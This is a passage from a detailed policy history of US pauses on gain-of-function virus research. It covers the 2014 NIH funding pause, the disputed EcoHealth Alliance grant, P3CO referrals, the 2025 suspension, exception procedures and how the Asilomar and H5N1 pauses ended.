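Some recipients called the letters "cease-and-desist" letters in an NPR report carried by KPBS (2014). The pause covered an effort to develop a small-animal model for MERS, which researchers lacked at the time. Making a human virus cause disease in a small animal makes it more harmful in a mammal, so the work came close to the literal wording of the pause, although the fears that led to the pause were about people. Ralph Baric, a coronavirus geneticist, told WFDD he was surprised that SARS and MERS were included at all.

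By late December, NIH had told some investigators that their MERS and influenza studies could resume, according to *NIH Resumes MERS, Flu Studies* (Root, 2014). Yet the Government Accountability Office's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) reports that NIH eventually identified 21 projects or awards with covered experiments. Unless officials had changed what they counted as a project, they identified at least three of these after sending the first letters, when the count was 18. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* compares the original 18 with 1,008 NIAID grants in fiscal 2013. The pause therefore affected a small part of the institute's work, but these figures don't show how many covered projects the staff overlooked.

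### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

The most disputed decision came in July 2016, more than twenty months into the pause. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied how wildlife diseases reach people, had held a NIAID grant on bat coronaviruses since May 2014. It passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH has no direct relationship with organisations its grantees pay, so it relied on EcoHealth to supervise the work there.

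Two detailed accounts describe what followed. *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) is an audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* is by U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group that obtained officials' emails through a lawsuit. The group quotes mostly critics of the grant, but the emails are first-hand evidence.

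In September 2015, eleven months after the pause began, the Wuhan laboratory combined parts of different SARS-like bat coronaviruses into two new viruses. EcoHealth sent NIAID a progress report in May 2016 and proposed to test whether the new viruses could infect cells and mice, and to make similar viruses related to MERS. On 28 May the two NIAID officials who managed the grant wrote that the work might fall under the pause and asked EcoHealth for information that would settle the question.

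Peter Daszak, EcoHealth's president, replied on 8 June. He argued that the first two viruses were only "SARS-like", so a pause on SARS viruses did not cover them. He added that nobody had shown that the virus used as their starting point infected people, and that an earlier study suggested the combinations would be no more harmful. He thought the MERS-like viruses were highly unlikely to cause disease because they were so distant from the human strain. He proposed that if any new virus grew much better than expected, EcoHealth would stop the experiments with it, tell NIAID and help decide what to do next.

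In his reply, Daszak cited a paper published that year but did not mention its conclusion that this group of bat viruses could infect people directly and might spread among them to a limited extent. An official who relied on the letter would have underestimated the uncertainty.

The programme officer, Erik Stemmy, forwarded the plan and Daszak's assurances to more than a dozen colleagues who served as an informal review group. Linda Lambert, who ran NIAID's respiratory diseases branch, replied that the SARS-like viruses were "technically not covered by the pause". She thought gain of function might occur in the MERS-like work, but was satisfied with the promised stopping rule. Three others wrote that they agreed or had no concerns.

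One of the three, Irene Glowinski, had second thoughts the next day and asked whether American money was going to China. After the decision had gone out, she also asked whether anyone had to approve the Wuhan laboratory's containment. Colleagues then debated whether separate US rules for especially dangerous pathogens applied, because one of the new viruses included a SARS gene. One of them guessed that a single gene "should be OK", and the discussion ended. Nobody asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps administer those rules.

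NIAID ruled on 7 July that the work was outside the pause because nobody could reasonably anticipate that the new viruses would be more harmful or transmissible in mammals. It also made Daszak's offer a condition, so EcoHealth had to stop and report if viral growth exceeded a limit. When the P3CO framework replaced the pause, NIAID reviewed the grant again and decided in July 2018 that it was outside the framework too. In the award for the grant's fifth year, NIAID required EcoHealth to notify it immediately if a new virus grew more than ten times as well as the natural strains, and warned that further work might then need review by the health department.

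The condition was sensible because officials who were unsure of their forecast could let the experiments begin and reconsider once there were results. But this depended on officials receiving the results, and they did not receive them for almost two years.

EcoHealth's report on the fifth year was due at the end of September 2019. EcoHealth started it in NIH's online system that July but did not submit it until 3 August 2021, after NIH had asked for it. NIH's rules required staff to follow up on a missing report within 30 days, and the auditors found no sign that anyone had done so. When NIH staff read the report, they concluded that one of the Wuhan experiments had exceeded the growth limit and that EcoHealth should have told them immediately.

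EcoHealth disputed this, denying that the experiment showed enhanced growth and saying that it had in any case described the same experiment in its report on the fourth year. NIH could not establish whether the two experiments were the same, and said that an entry in a routine progress report is not immediate notification. The auditors agreed with NIH on that point, but found that it had never explained how or by when a grantee had to give such notice. If EcoHealth had already reported the experiment, NIH officials had the result and did nothing with it.

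### The sanctions, and the argument over the ruling

NIH's first attempt to punish EcoHealth failed on procedural grounds. In April 2020, shortly after raising the possibility that the Wuhan institute had released the pandemic virus, NIH terminated the grant "for convenience", a reason federal regulations do not recognise. It withdrew the termination in July and suspended the grant instead. It then asked EcoHealth for records from the institute, but EcoHealth could not get them because the institute had stopped cooperating.

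On 15 May 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) suspended EcoHealth from federal funding and proposed to debar it, which would exclude it from federal grants and contracts for a set period (*Action Referral Memorandum*, 2024). Six days later officials proposed the same for Daszak. According to KTVZ's *US government suspends funding for virus research group*, HHS faulted EcoHealth for failing to monitor virus growth adequately, to tell NIH that viruses had apparently passed the limit, and to hand over information on time. HHS made both debarments final in January 2025, with its *Notice of Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025) and a matching decision on Daszak. U.S. Right to Know reports that they last at least five years. By then Daszak was no longer EcoHealth's president, and the organisation has since dissolved.

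The offences in that list are failures to monitor and report. They do not settle whether NIAID classified the research correctly. The auditors said they had not examined that question because it was scientific.

Critics say NIAID got it wrong. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers professor who has long opposed this kind of research, calls the approval a clear violation of the pause and Lambert's reading a "deliberate misrepresentation". The pause applied to "SARS viruses", which critics take to include close relatives of the original. They also note that at least one of the new viruses grew far better in mice than its parent. They think officials should have scrutinised such experiments before the viruses existed, which the 2015 start had made impossible.

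Because the pause's test was what researchers could reasonably anticipate, defenders argue that a surprising result does not show that the forecast was unreasonable. They add that the original bat virus could already infect human cells, so a modified virus that also infected them had gained nothing in that respect. The Congressional Research Service records this second argument alongside the critics' case. Daszak, like Fauci, told Congress that the work did not meet the definition.

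NIAID's ruling was defensible on the wording alone, because "SARS viruses" was ambiguous and the definition depended on a forecast. The process behind it is much harder to defend, because NIAID's staff took most of their evidence from the person whose grant was at stake, several of them answered in a line or two, and no one outside the institute checked the reasoning. At a U.S. House hearing in 2024, a committee chairman blamed wider "inadequacies in the NIH grant management and oversight process", and the audit supports that complaint.

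None of this is direct evidence about where COVID-19 came from. NIH told the auditors that it did not believe either experiment was connected with the pandemic virus. U.S. Right to Know, which is unlikely to defend the grant, agrees that the viruses in these experiments were too different genetically to have given rise to it. NIAID could have classified the grant correctly or incorrectly whether the pandemic began in nature or in a laboratory.

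### Why so few projects reached P3CO review

Under the P3CO framework, a group from across the health department did the second review, but it could consider only the proposals that a funding agency sent it. By September 2022, almost five years after the framework began, it had received three proposals, all from NIAID and all on influenza. Two were 2013 grants that the 2014 pause had stopped, so NIAID had referred only one newer proposal.

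By July 2025 the total was four, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Over much of that period, NIH was supporting 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year on the agents listed in the DURC policies. Most of those would never have met the P3CO definition, so the gap is not a rate of missed cases, but it gives some idea of how selective the screening was.

The framework's narrow definition is partly responsible. The NSABB warned in its 2023 draft that the emphasis on "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent pathogens could cause officials to overlook relevant research, the Washington Examiner reported in *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*. The CDC and the Food and Drug Administration also told GAO that they did not typically fund such work, so NIAID was practically the only possible source of referrals.

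The procedure further reduced the number of projects referred for departmental review. At NIAID, a programme officer first picked out proposals that might qualify, and then a committee of the institute's own staff and leaders decided which to refer. When the committee thought a proposal needed departmental review, the applicants could go through with it, change or remove the work in question, or submit a new proposal. Applicants facing a slow review with an uncertain outcome had good reason to drop the experiment, so some referrals may be missing because the framework deterred the work. Nobody has published a count of proposals changed in this way.

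GAO focused on the lack of a standard for "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some readers would take the phrase to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". Officials from the health department and the CDC acknowledged that it was subjective. NIH officials called the criteria well defined, though NIAID had needed to write its own guidance. GAO concluded that the health department could not be sure it was seeing every relevant proposal, and recommended that it write a standard. The department neither agreed nor disagreed, and had not written one by December 2025.

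In its guidance, NIAID told staff to "err on the side of inclusion" when deciding whether to send a proposal to the committee, but the handling of two later EcoHealth grants suggests that staff did not always do so. In April 2020, staff noticed a reference to possible enhanced pandemic pathogens in an application on viruses in Southeast Asia. They asked EcoHealth for details, decided within a week that the work did not qualify, and added a stopping rule in case it later did, but never referred the application to the committee. For the other grant, on Nipah virus in Bangladesh, NIAID told the HHS Office of Inspector General that it had reviewed the application and found it outside the framework, but supplied no further record that it had considered a referral. The auditors recommended that NIH check whether staff were following the instruction.

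### The sorting of 2025

NIH used two methods at once to identify projects covered by the 2025 suspension. On 18 June it gave grant holders until the end of the month to finish searching their own portfolios (NIH, 2025). Meanwhile, the director's office asked NIAID for a list of projects that might be covered.

NIAID staff drew up the list and then shortened it, removing projects they judged safe. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full version. NIH defended the order in a statement on X, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. It argued that the office had asked which projects could *potentially* fall under the definition, and that staff had "inappropriately" decided which ones did.

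As a result, more than 40 awards were suspended. Treatment Action Group (2025), an activist organisation that works on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 that concerned tuberculosis. The group drew on reporting in *Science*, *Nature* and *The Washington Post*. *Science* had obtained a letter in which Memoli flagged another 172 awards to the White House for possible suspension, and the *Post* had reported that he added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's reviewers considered safe.

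Treatment Action Group found that officials had flagged twelve of the tuberculosis awards under the part of the order's definition that covers resistance to drugs and other treatments. The group says that most of the suspended studies use common techniques to learn how the bacterium resists antibiotics, survives treatment or evades the immune system, and that some aimed to weaken it. It objects that every award had already passed peer review and complied with existing biosafety rules, and that the danger from this research is small compared with that of a disease that kills more than a million people a year. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) told NIH's director in a letter on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions had affected "research long recognized as essential to public health".

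These objectors have grants and patients at stake, but their complaint is strengthened by the fact that the reviewers best qualified to apply the definition had done so and a superior overruled them. By NIH's own account, the superior did not dispute their scientific assessment. NIH's reply would be reasonable if the pause had been short, since a complete list is worth a week or two of unnecessary delay. But NIH still had the flagged projects paused in July 2026, more than a year later. By then, being flagged as potentially covered had harmed researchers about as much as a final decision against them would have.

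### The errors that each sorter invites

Investigators know more about their experiments than anybody else, but they also have the most to lose by saying that a rule applies, so they may leave covered work out. They can do this honestly, because a researcher who believes in a project tends to find the reassuring study more persuasive than the worrying one, as Daszak's letter illustrates. The opposite risk arises when an entire university could lose its funding for wrongly leaving a project out. An administrator with twelve days to search hundreds of grants is then safest reporting anything doubtful, and harmless work stops.

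A funder can compare many projects and interpret the rules the same way for all of them. But its staff usually rely on the applicant's description of the experiment, and they chose to fund it. NIAID's staff tended to interpret coverage narrowly in both 2016 and 2025. Nobody above them reviewed the decision in 2016, but somebody did in 2025, for political as much as scientific reasons, since the White House had already announced that such research was dangerous. Funder classification can therefore cover too few projects or too many, depending on whether the programme staff or the leadership has the final say.

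No wholly outside body sorted projects in any of these episodes, so its likely errors must largely be inferred. Outsiders would care less about keeping a particular laboratory open, but they would understand less about the experiment and could easily mistake an unfamiliar technique for a dangerous one. They would also be slow if every doubtful case went to them. Their greatest weakness is that someone else usually decides which projects they see. The P3CO group was the closest to an outside judge, but it could not have corrected NIAID's decisions on EcoHealth because NIAID never referred them. A panel that could pull a random sample of unreferred projects would have a chance of finding such cases without reviewing every grant.

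## Exceptions that let research continue

The scientists who stopped their own experiments in 1974 and 2012 set up no procedure for exceptions, and nobody had the authority to grant one. The US government could grant exceptions to its 2014 funding pause. An investigator who received a letter from NIAID about a project could show that the pause did not cover the experiments, change them so that it no longer did, or obtain an exception that allowed the covered project to continue.

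NIAID staff could settle the first two possibilities, but an exception required the NIH director's approval, so investigators had good reason to argue first about whether the pause covered their work. When NIAID (2016) asked EcoHealth Alliance whether its coronavirus work fell under the pause, the letter offered a choice between altering and dropping any covered aims and did not mention exceptions.

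### Work that the pause left alone

The exclusions in the 2014 pause covered a good deal of ordinary virology. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the disputed ferret studies, relied on the exclusion for work that produced no infectious virus. He told CIDRAP, in *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, that his group had been studying how bird flu adapts to mammals in a system without live virus. Once the pause ended, he planned to propose testing the same changes in the virus itself, a step that worried critics and that the pause had blocked.

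Surveillance, the collection and analysis of viruses that circulate in people and animals, could also continue as long as researchers did not make the samples more transmissible or harmful. The U.S. Government set much the same condition for tests of natural viruses. Coverage therefore depended on what a laboratory did to a virus, regardless of the reason.

Some of the first stop-work orders went beyond these limits. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, told the NSABB in October 2014 that her order covered projects that included surveillance of circulating flu viruses, as KBIA (2014) reported. NIH had told her to stop despite the written exclusion. By late November, NIAID had sent clarification letters to all the researchers who received the original ones, according to the NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014).

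Two other agencies cleared their own work. At the November meeting, a CDC official said an internal biosecurity board had found that the pause did not cover the agency's projects on vaccines and antiviral resistance. An agriculture department official said the pause did not cover its bird flu research either. That research used poultry, whereas the pause concerned mammals. Both decisions may well have been correct, but neither agency had to put its findings in writing or explain its reasoning to anyone outside the agency.

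Applicants could also redesign a project. In its notice *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), NIH said it would keep accepting applications for covered studies, and that including such work would not affect scientific reviewers' scores. Programme officials would then see whether the applicant could switch to experiments the pause did not cover.

The P3CO framework exempted all surveillance, which made it more permissive than the pause had been. Tom Inglesby, who directed the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins, told CIDRAP that this was a potentially serious weakness, because calling a project surveillance doesn't make a new strain less dangerous. He was right about the risk, and the pause's 2014 wording had protected routine monitoring without creating this problem.

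### The written finding of urgency

The exception to the pause took up one footnote in the October 2014 policy, which ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, hosts online. The head of a federal funding agency could exempt research after determining that it was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". The U.S. Government set out the procedure a month later:

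1. The investigator contacted the programme or contract officer at the agency that funded the work.
2. Agency staff considered whether the pause covered the experiments and, if it did, whether they met the test of urgency.
3. If staff thought that the research might meet the test, they referred it to the head of the agency.
4. The head made the decision and recorded it in writing.
5. Staff told the investigator the result.

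Dennis Dixon, a NIAID branch chief, told the NSABB that a request for an exception at NIH went from the programme officer to an internal committee, then to the NIAID director's office, and finally to the NIH director. NIH also consulted the health department and notified the Executive Office of the President. Reviewers could reject a doubtful request at several later stages, but a programme officer could also stop a good one at the start, because only requests that staff found plausible went up to the director.

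The word "urgently" made the test much stricter. Epstein explains that even necessary research did not qualify if it could wait until the government had a procedure for approving it. Virologists could argue that nearly all their work was necessary to prepare for a pandemic, but far fewer could argue that a one-year delay would do serious damage. Officials expected the pause to last a year, but it lasted more than three. Some work that could safely have waited until late 2015 may not have been able to wait until December 2017, so more projects should have qualified under the same wording as time went on.

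Risk was not part of the test, so the head of an agency did not have to find that an experiment was safe or that its benefits exceeded its dangers. Read literally, the clause could allow a hazardous project if it was urgent and would exclude a harmless one that could wait.

The clause applied to every federal funder. Epstein notes that this removed any impression that another agency might pay for what the health department could not. It also meant that the head of each agency decided on exceptions for its own projects. When a board member asked about national security, a White House official replied that NIH would mainly consider public health and that other agencies might look at security more closely. The only exceptions Dixon knew of at the time concerned public health.

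### Ten exceptions among 21 projects

The first exceptions came quickly. In November 2014 the NSABB voted 20 to 1 for a statement urging the government to speed up the process, because scientists feared that the pause could halt research critical to public health. Mark Denison, a coronavirus researcher at Vanderbilt, told the board that the pause affected few laboratories but had a large effect on each.

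In mid-December, coronavirus researchers defended their work at a National Academy of Sciences meeting, and the next day some of them learned they could resume it. KRCU's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014) quotes an NIH spokeswoman who confirmed seven exceptions, covering all five studies using a mouse model for MERS and two on flu.

When the pause ended in December 2017, Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, said that it had stopped 21 studies and that NIH had funded 10 of them through case-by-case exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Seven of the ten exemptions therefore date from the first two months of the pause.

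The total of 21 is three more than the first 18 letters, but officials may have added more than three projects, since some of the original 18 may have turned out to be outside the pause. News reports disagree about whether the 21 had started. Scientific American calls them proposed studies, while Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* (2017) describes projects already underway. The share that received exceptions, a little under half, is best treated as approximate.

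For the eleven projects without exceptions, the only breakdown by virus comes from a popular website, Science Trends' *U.S. Has Lifted A 3-Year Long Ban On Creating Deadly Viruses*, which counts eight on flu and three on MERS. It describes the flu studies as seasonal, which does not fit Ron Fouchier's bird flu work, so the numbers need some caution too. Put together with the NIH figures, they give this picture:

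| | MERS | Influenza | MERS or influenza, split not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions by 18 December 2014 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Later exceptions | – | – | 3 | 3 |
| No exception | 3 | 8 | 0 | 11 |
| Total | 8 | 10 | 3 | 21 |

NIH exempted a larger share of MERS projects than influenza projects, however the three unallocated projects are divided. If all three concerned influenza, NIH exempted five of 13 influenza projects and five of eight MERS projects. Any other division would widen the gap.

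NIH favoured MERS studies because researchers had no small animal in which to test vaccines and drugs, and the studies aimed to provide one. By November 2014 the virus had infected more than 900 people and killed over a third of them. Ralph Baric, who had stopped his own mouse experiments at NIH's request, told WFDD that adapting the virus to mice made it less able to infect human cells. Inglesby, a prominent critic of the ferret studies, accepted the researchers' case at the December meeting and thought it reasonable to end the moratorium on coronavirus work.

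Both men argued that the experiments were fairly safe. That was a reason to narrow the pause to exclude them, but the exception clause covered only urgent research. The MERS studies received exceptions because they could plausibly be considered both safe and urgent. A similar study on a virus that was not causing an outbreak would have been just as safe but would probably have stayed on hold.

The eleven remaining projects had not all been refused waivers. Fouchier, whose laboratory received stop-work orders, told KRCU that he had not applied for one and had asked the government to define the experiments of concern more clearly. NIH's refusal rate cannot be calculated without the number of requests. When the pause ended, officials had not decided what to do with the studies still on hold, according to UW–Madison's *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*. Newser, citing *Science*,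 reports that Collins called them "probably obsolete", but two stopped flu grants later went through P3CO review.

### The older rule in the NIH Guidelines

The first version of the NIH Guidelines, in 1976, prohibited several kinds of recombinant DNA experiment outright, including the deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment. The 1978 revision allowed the director of NIH to make exceptions. The director had to take advice from the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, a national panel, give the public notice and a chance to comment, and determine that the experiment presented no significant risk to health or the environment. NIH then set the containment required for the experiment.

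Applicants under the 1978 rule had to show that their work was safe enough, whether or not it was urgent. That suited a permanent set of rules, under which a delay might have lasted forever. In 2014 officials expected a new policy within a year, so they could reasonably tell most researchers to wait for it. They had also paused the research because they did not yet trust any estimate of its risk, which made a safety test hard to apply.

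The difference in publicity is harder to justify. NIH paid for much of the research in both periods, so neither decision was fully independent. But in 1978 a critic could learn about a request and object before the director ruled, while the 2014 procedure required a written decision but provided for notifying only the investigator. A few other prohibitions in biology also allow licensed exceptions. In Britain, for example, a regulator can approve mitochondrial donation, an IVF technique that uses a donor's healthy mitochondria.

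### Faster review under the 2026 policy

President Trump's order of May 2025 required agency heads to report any exception from the suspension to the White House science office for review. The policy of July 2026 replaces exceptions with a faster form of the ordinary review. The head of a research agency, or a representative, may ask the new independent panel (the ITPRB) for an expedited decision after consulting the director of OSTP and the president's national security adviser. The potential benefits must exceed the potential risks, and the U.S. Government requires the project to meet one of two further conditions:

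- it results directly from a declared public health or agricultural emergency and is necessary for an effective response;
- it is critical to national security.

The panel must be able to finish an expedited review within 30 days, or sooner for pressing national security aims, while the target for an ordinary review is 90 days. Both kinds of review determine whether the experiment counts as dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. If it does, federal agencies may not fund it, even in a declared emergency. For example, officials might want to make an outbreak virus resistant to the main drug against it so that doctors can prepare for natural resistance. Drug resistance is one of the seven listed outcomes, so federal agencies could not fund the project if the resistant virus could cause serious harm to society.

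The 2014 clause, by contrast, permitted research that the pause covered. The 2026 wording is also narrower about timing. The MERS mouse studies were done to prepare for a possible epidemic rather than in response to a declared emergency in the United States. Similar work today would probably need the ordinary review, unless someone judged it critical to national security. Even the faster route is closed until the 2025 suspension ends.

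The policy does not clearly exempt medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and treatments. Its opening section says that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products or of countermeasures against bioterrorism. But neither that passage nor the footnote on weighing benefits states that a project which meets the DGOF definition may go ahead because it would help to make a vaccine. The P3CO framework, by contrast, exempted vaccine production outright. A company that grows an altered strain for a vaccine will probably argue that the strain could not cause serious harm, and will need its funder to agree.

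### Do exceptions help a pause or hollow it out?

People who want a workable pause have two arguments for exceptions. Officials who define the paused research in a hurry will include some work by mistake, and exceptions let that work continue without reopening the whole policy. Deciding individual cases also gives reviewers practice before they have to run a permanent system.

The 2014 record supports the first argument well. The five MERS mouse studies made up almost a quarter of the affected projects, and even a leading critic of gain-of-function research wanted them to resume. If the studies had stayed on hold for three years, researchers would have lacked a tool for testing treatments during a continuing outbreak. Letting them resume made the pause only slightly less protective.

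There is less evidence about practice. Collins told Scientific American that the 2017 framework was "just a way of regularizing the process", which suggests that NIH saw the exceptions as a trial run. NIH staff may have learned from the exceptions, but they had been judging urgency, whereas the new framework covered alternatives, containment and the balance of risk and benefit. Other agencies and universities could learn very little from decisions that NIH sent to individual investigators. In 2017 Inglesby was still suggesting that funders publish their experience with the new reviews.

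Critics object that a funder which can exempt its own grantees may keep paying for whatever it already wanted to support. To them, exceptions for ten of 21 projects look bad, and Collins's remark that the new policy was not "a particularly significant change" makes them look worse, since the pause was supposed to interrupt normal practice. NIAID had chosen these projects, its staff decided which requests to consider, and the director of its parent agency signed the exceptions. The White House received notice of a request, but the published procedure did not require its agreement.

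The distribution of the exceptions weakens this charge. Half of them went to one type of study, which had a stated purpose and a critic's public support. Experiments like Fouchier's had caused the argument, and most of the flu projects stayed on hold. If NIH had been protecting its portfolio, it could easily have exempted more flu projects over three years.

The objection is stronger for the other five exceptions. In its December 2014 email, NIH gave no reason for exempting the two flu studies, and readers cannot tell from Collins's total what the three later projects were or why they could not wait. These five exceptions may have been as defensible as those for the mouse models. NIH could have let outsiders judge by publishing one page on each of the ten exceptions it granted over three years, explaining the research's purpose and urgency and leaving out any sensitive detail.

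## How pauses were brought to an end

Exceptions allowed individual projects to proceed, but all others had to wait for the pause to end. A pause can end when a fixed period runs out, when a particular event occurs (usually the adoption of a policy), or when the people who stopped work agree that they may start again.

| Pause | Stated exit | Expected length | Actual length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
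| Recombinant DNA, July 1974 | Better evaluation of the hazards, or adequate ways to prevent spread | None given, but a meeting planned for early 1975 | 7 months | Agreement at Asilomar on provisional rules |
| H5N1, January 2012 | A date | 60 days | About a year | A letter from the researchers who had stopped |
| Funding pause, October 2014 | Adoption of a new US policy | About a year | 38 months | The P3CO framework, for the health department only |
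| Suspension, May 2025 | A new policy, and later also agency guidance and a review panel | 120 days for the policy | At least 16 months | Still in force in early September 2026 |

Only the 1974 pause kept to its timetable, and its organisers had promised a meeting, not a result.

### Asilomar: provisional rules in place of a pause

The Berg letter asked scientists to pause until the hazards had been better evaluated or there were adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. It set no date for either, but it also proposed a meeting and written guidelines, so the scientists who stopped work knew roughly when and where the issue would be debated.

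The meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975, and participants were divided. James Watson had signed the letter but now wanted to drop the moratorium without new restrictions. Joshua Lederberg feared that provisional rules would harden into law. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained that scientists and their universities could face lawsuits if an experiment infected a technician or a neighbour. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and all but a few participants supported it the next morning.

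The Asilomar statement's central principle was that containment should match an experiment's estimated risk as closely as possible. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good laboratory practice to isolated rooms with airlocks and showers. Biological containment, which the biologist Sydney Brenner pressed for, meant using bacteria and carrier DNA too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The statement described four levels of risk, from minimal to high, and assigned types of experiment to them. For instance, joining animal-virus DNA to bacterial DNA called for a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host.

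The participants kept a few experiments on hold, including those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, those with toxin genes, and large-scale work that might make harmful products. Everything else could go ahead once a laboratory had the right containment, though some experiments still had to wait because nobody had yet produced a suitably weakened bacterium.

Strictly speaking, neither of Berg's conditions had been met. Seven months was too short to measure the hazards, and the best barrier against spread was still only an idea. Scientists at the conference instead asked how much protection an experiment needed given a rough estimate of its danger, a question they could answer without knowing whether the experiment was safe. The conference recommended starting with strict standards that could change as knowledge improved.

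NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the Asilomar conference closed. Critics complained that its first draft, in the summer of 1975, was laxer than the Asilomar statement, and the committee tightened it. NIH held a public hearing in February 1976 and issued the Guidelines on 23 June, 16 months after the conference. In the meantime, scientists worked under the Asilomar statement. If they had waited for the final rules, the pause would have lasted almost two years instead of seven months.

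### What Asilomar left out

The organisers confined the meeting to safety, keeping biological weapons and the ethics of altering the genes of people, animals and plants off the agenda. The participants were nearly all scientists. Some lawyers and about 16 journalists attended, but the journalists had to hold their reports until the meeting was over. Senator Edward Kennedy complained later in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut have since argued that the meeting set a lasting pattern in which researchers decide which risks matter and the public hears about it afterwards.

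Berg replied that the conference's job was limited to deciding whether and how the deferred experiments could resume, and that gene therapy and modified crops were still distant prospects. He also thought scientists had won the public's trust by raising the alarm about work they wanted to do.

The reply is fairly good on ethics. The experiments were on bacteria, and a four-day meeting that also tried to settle the ethics of human genetic engineering would probably have settled nothing. The reply is much weaker on deliberate misuse. Soviet scientists attended the conference while their government was building a secret weapons programme that drew on the new genetics. Discussing misuse at Asilomar would hardly have stopped that programme, since the Soviet government had carried on with it after signing the 1972 treaty against biological weapons. But the omission carried over into the NIH Guidelines,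 which dealt with accidents and were no help in 2011, when officials worried that somebody might copy the ferret studies.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon showed that the public could take part in ending a pause. In the summer of 1976, Harvard planned a laboratory for the riskier permitted experiments. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, objected, and the city council asked for a three-month halt, which it later extended. A board of local residents heard evidence from scientists on both sides and recommended that the work proceed under the NIH Guidelines with some additional safeguards. The council made this law in February 1977, about seven months after the halt began. The residents took as long as the scientists had and reached a similar answer, but they had the advantage of judging rules that NIH had already written.

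About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for a fiftieth-anniversary conference. Its organisers took up much of what the first meeting had left out, including biological weapons and pathogen research, and invited social scientists, artists and others from outside the laboratory. The conference produced a collection of separate appeals rather than one agreed set of rules, which was reasonable because it had no pause to end. The contrast also suggests that the narrow guest list and agenda of 1975 helped that meeting reach a decision in four days, because the participants agreed on the question and all wanted to get back to work.

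### H5N1: 60 days that became a year

In January 2012, the influenza researchers said they would pause their work for 60 days to allow time "to find the best solutions for opportunities and challenges" arising from it. They did not say how anyone could tell whether this had been achieved.

The 60-day pause was never likely to be long enough, because governments had only begun to discuss the research. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February recommended a longer one. The researchers extended the pause for almost eight more months, and then three of the leading flu scientists called for an end to it. They wrote that the conditions for resuming had been met in some countries and nearly met in others (Epstein). In January 2013 the 39 original signatories and one more declared the moratorium over.

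The pause had been meant to end on a set date, but it ended when the researchers who had stopped work agreed to resume. The timing also varied by country, because the signatories asked colleagues not to restart where a government was still deciding on its conditions for the research. This ruled out the United States and US-funded laboratories elsewhere, but only briefly, as the US health department issued its H5N1 framework on 21 February.

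Letting each country set its own conditions kept the slowest government from holding up the others. But similar work could then resume in one country while it remained on hold in another, even though an escaped virus could spread across borders. The people who wanted to resume were also the ones who judged that the conditions had been met. They had some outside support for that judgment, including the December 2012 workshop at NIH, but they did not need the agreement of any independent body.

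### 2014–17: the stages of a 38-month pause

The White House tied the end of the 2014 pause to an event. It would last until "a robust and broad deliberative process" produced a new government policy, supposedly within about a year. The process had several stages, and each depended on the one before:

1. The National Academies held a symposium in December 2014 on how to assess the risks and benefits.
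2. The NSABB spent until May 2015 settling what the assessment should cover.
3. Gryphon Scientific carried out the assessment, and delivered its final report in April 2016.
4. A second National Academies symposium, in March 2016, discussed Gryphon's results and the NSABB's draft advice.
5. The NSABB delivered its recommendations in May 2016.
6. The White House science office, OSTP, worked out a government-wide policy with other agencies and published it as guidance on 9 January 2017.
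7. The health department wrote its own procedure, the P3CO framework, and issued it on 19 December 2017.

The timetable failed early, since by October 2015, when the year was up, Gryphon had not published even a draft.

#### The Gryphon assessment

Gryphon's report ran to about 1,000 pages and had three main parts, on accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits. Its analysts modelled how a virus might escape from a laboratory and spread, and compared the altered virus with the natural strain it came from. They relied more on history and interviews to assess deliberate misuse, because theft and sabotage are too rare to model well. They assessed the benefits qualitatively, after asking researchers and health officials what each type of experiment had contributed and whether a safer method could do the same job.

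Gryphon Scientific's 2016 report, *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research*, found that most of the changes researchers might make to influenza viruses and coronaviruses would add little to the danger of a pandemic. A few would add a great deal, such as making a coronavirus spread more easily among people or helping an influenza virus evade existing immunity. The report found the clearest benefits in adapting flu strains for vaccine production and developing animal models for coronaviruses, both of which critics of the ferret studies were mostly willing to accept.

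Critics objected mainly that the report gave relative estimates of accident risk. Knowing that one virus is ten times as risky as another does not allow an official to judge whether either risk is acceptable. Gryphon's analysts had a good reason to use relative estimates, because laboratories do not report accidents consistently enough to support absolute ones. But the Cambridge Working Group had asked for a quantitative assessment before research resumed, and the report supplied only part of one. It expressed risks partly in numbers and benefits in words, so nobody could subtract one from the other. Some critics also objected that NIH, the main funder of the research, paid for the assessment.

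The report still helped the people drafting the policy separate a small group of dangerous experiments from the rest. The NSABB based its advice on that distinction, concluding that most gain-of-function research needed no further oversight, that a small subset did, and that some experiments should not be done at all. In an ethical analysis commissioned for the same process, Selgelid pointed out that even perfect data would not settle how much risk is worth taking for a given benefit.

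#### Nineteen months of advice, nineteen months of drafting

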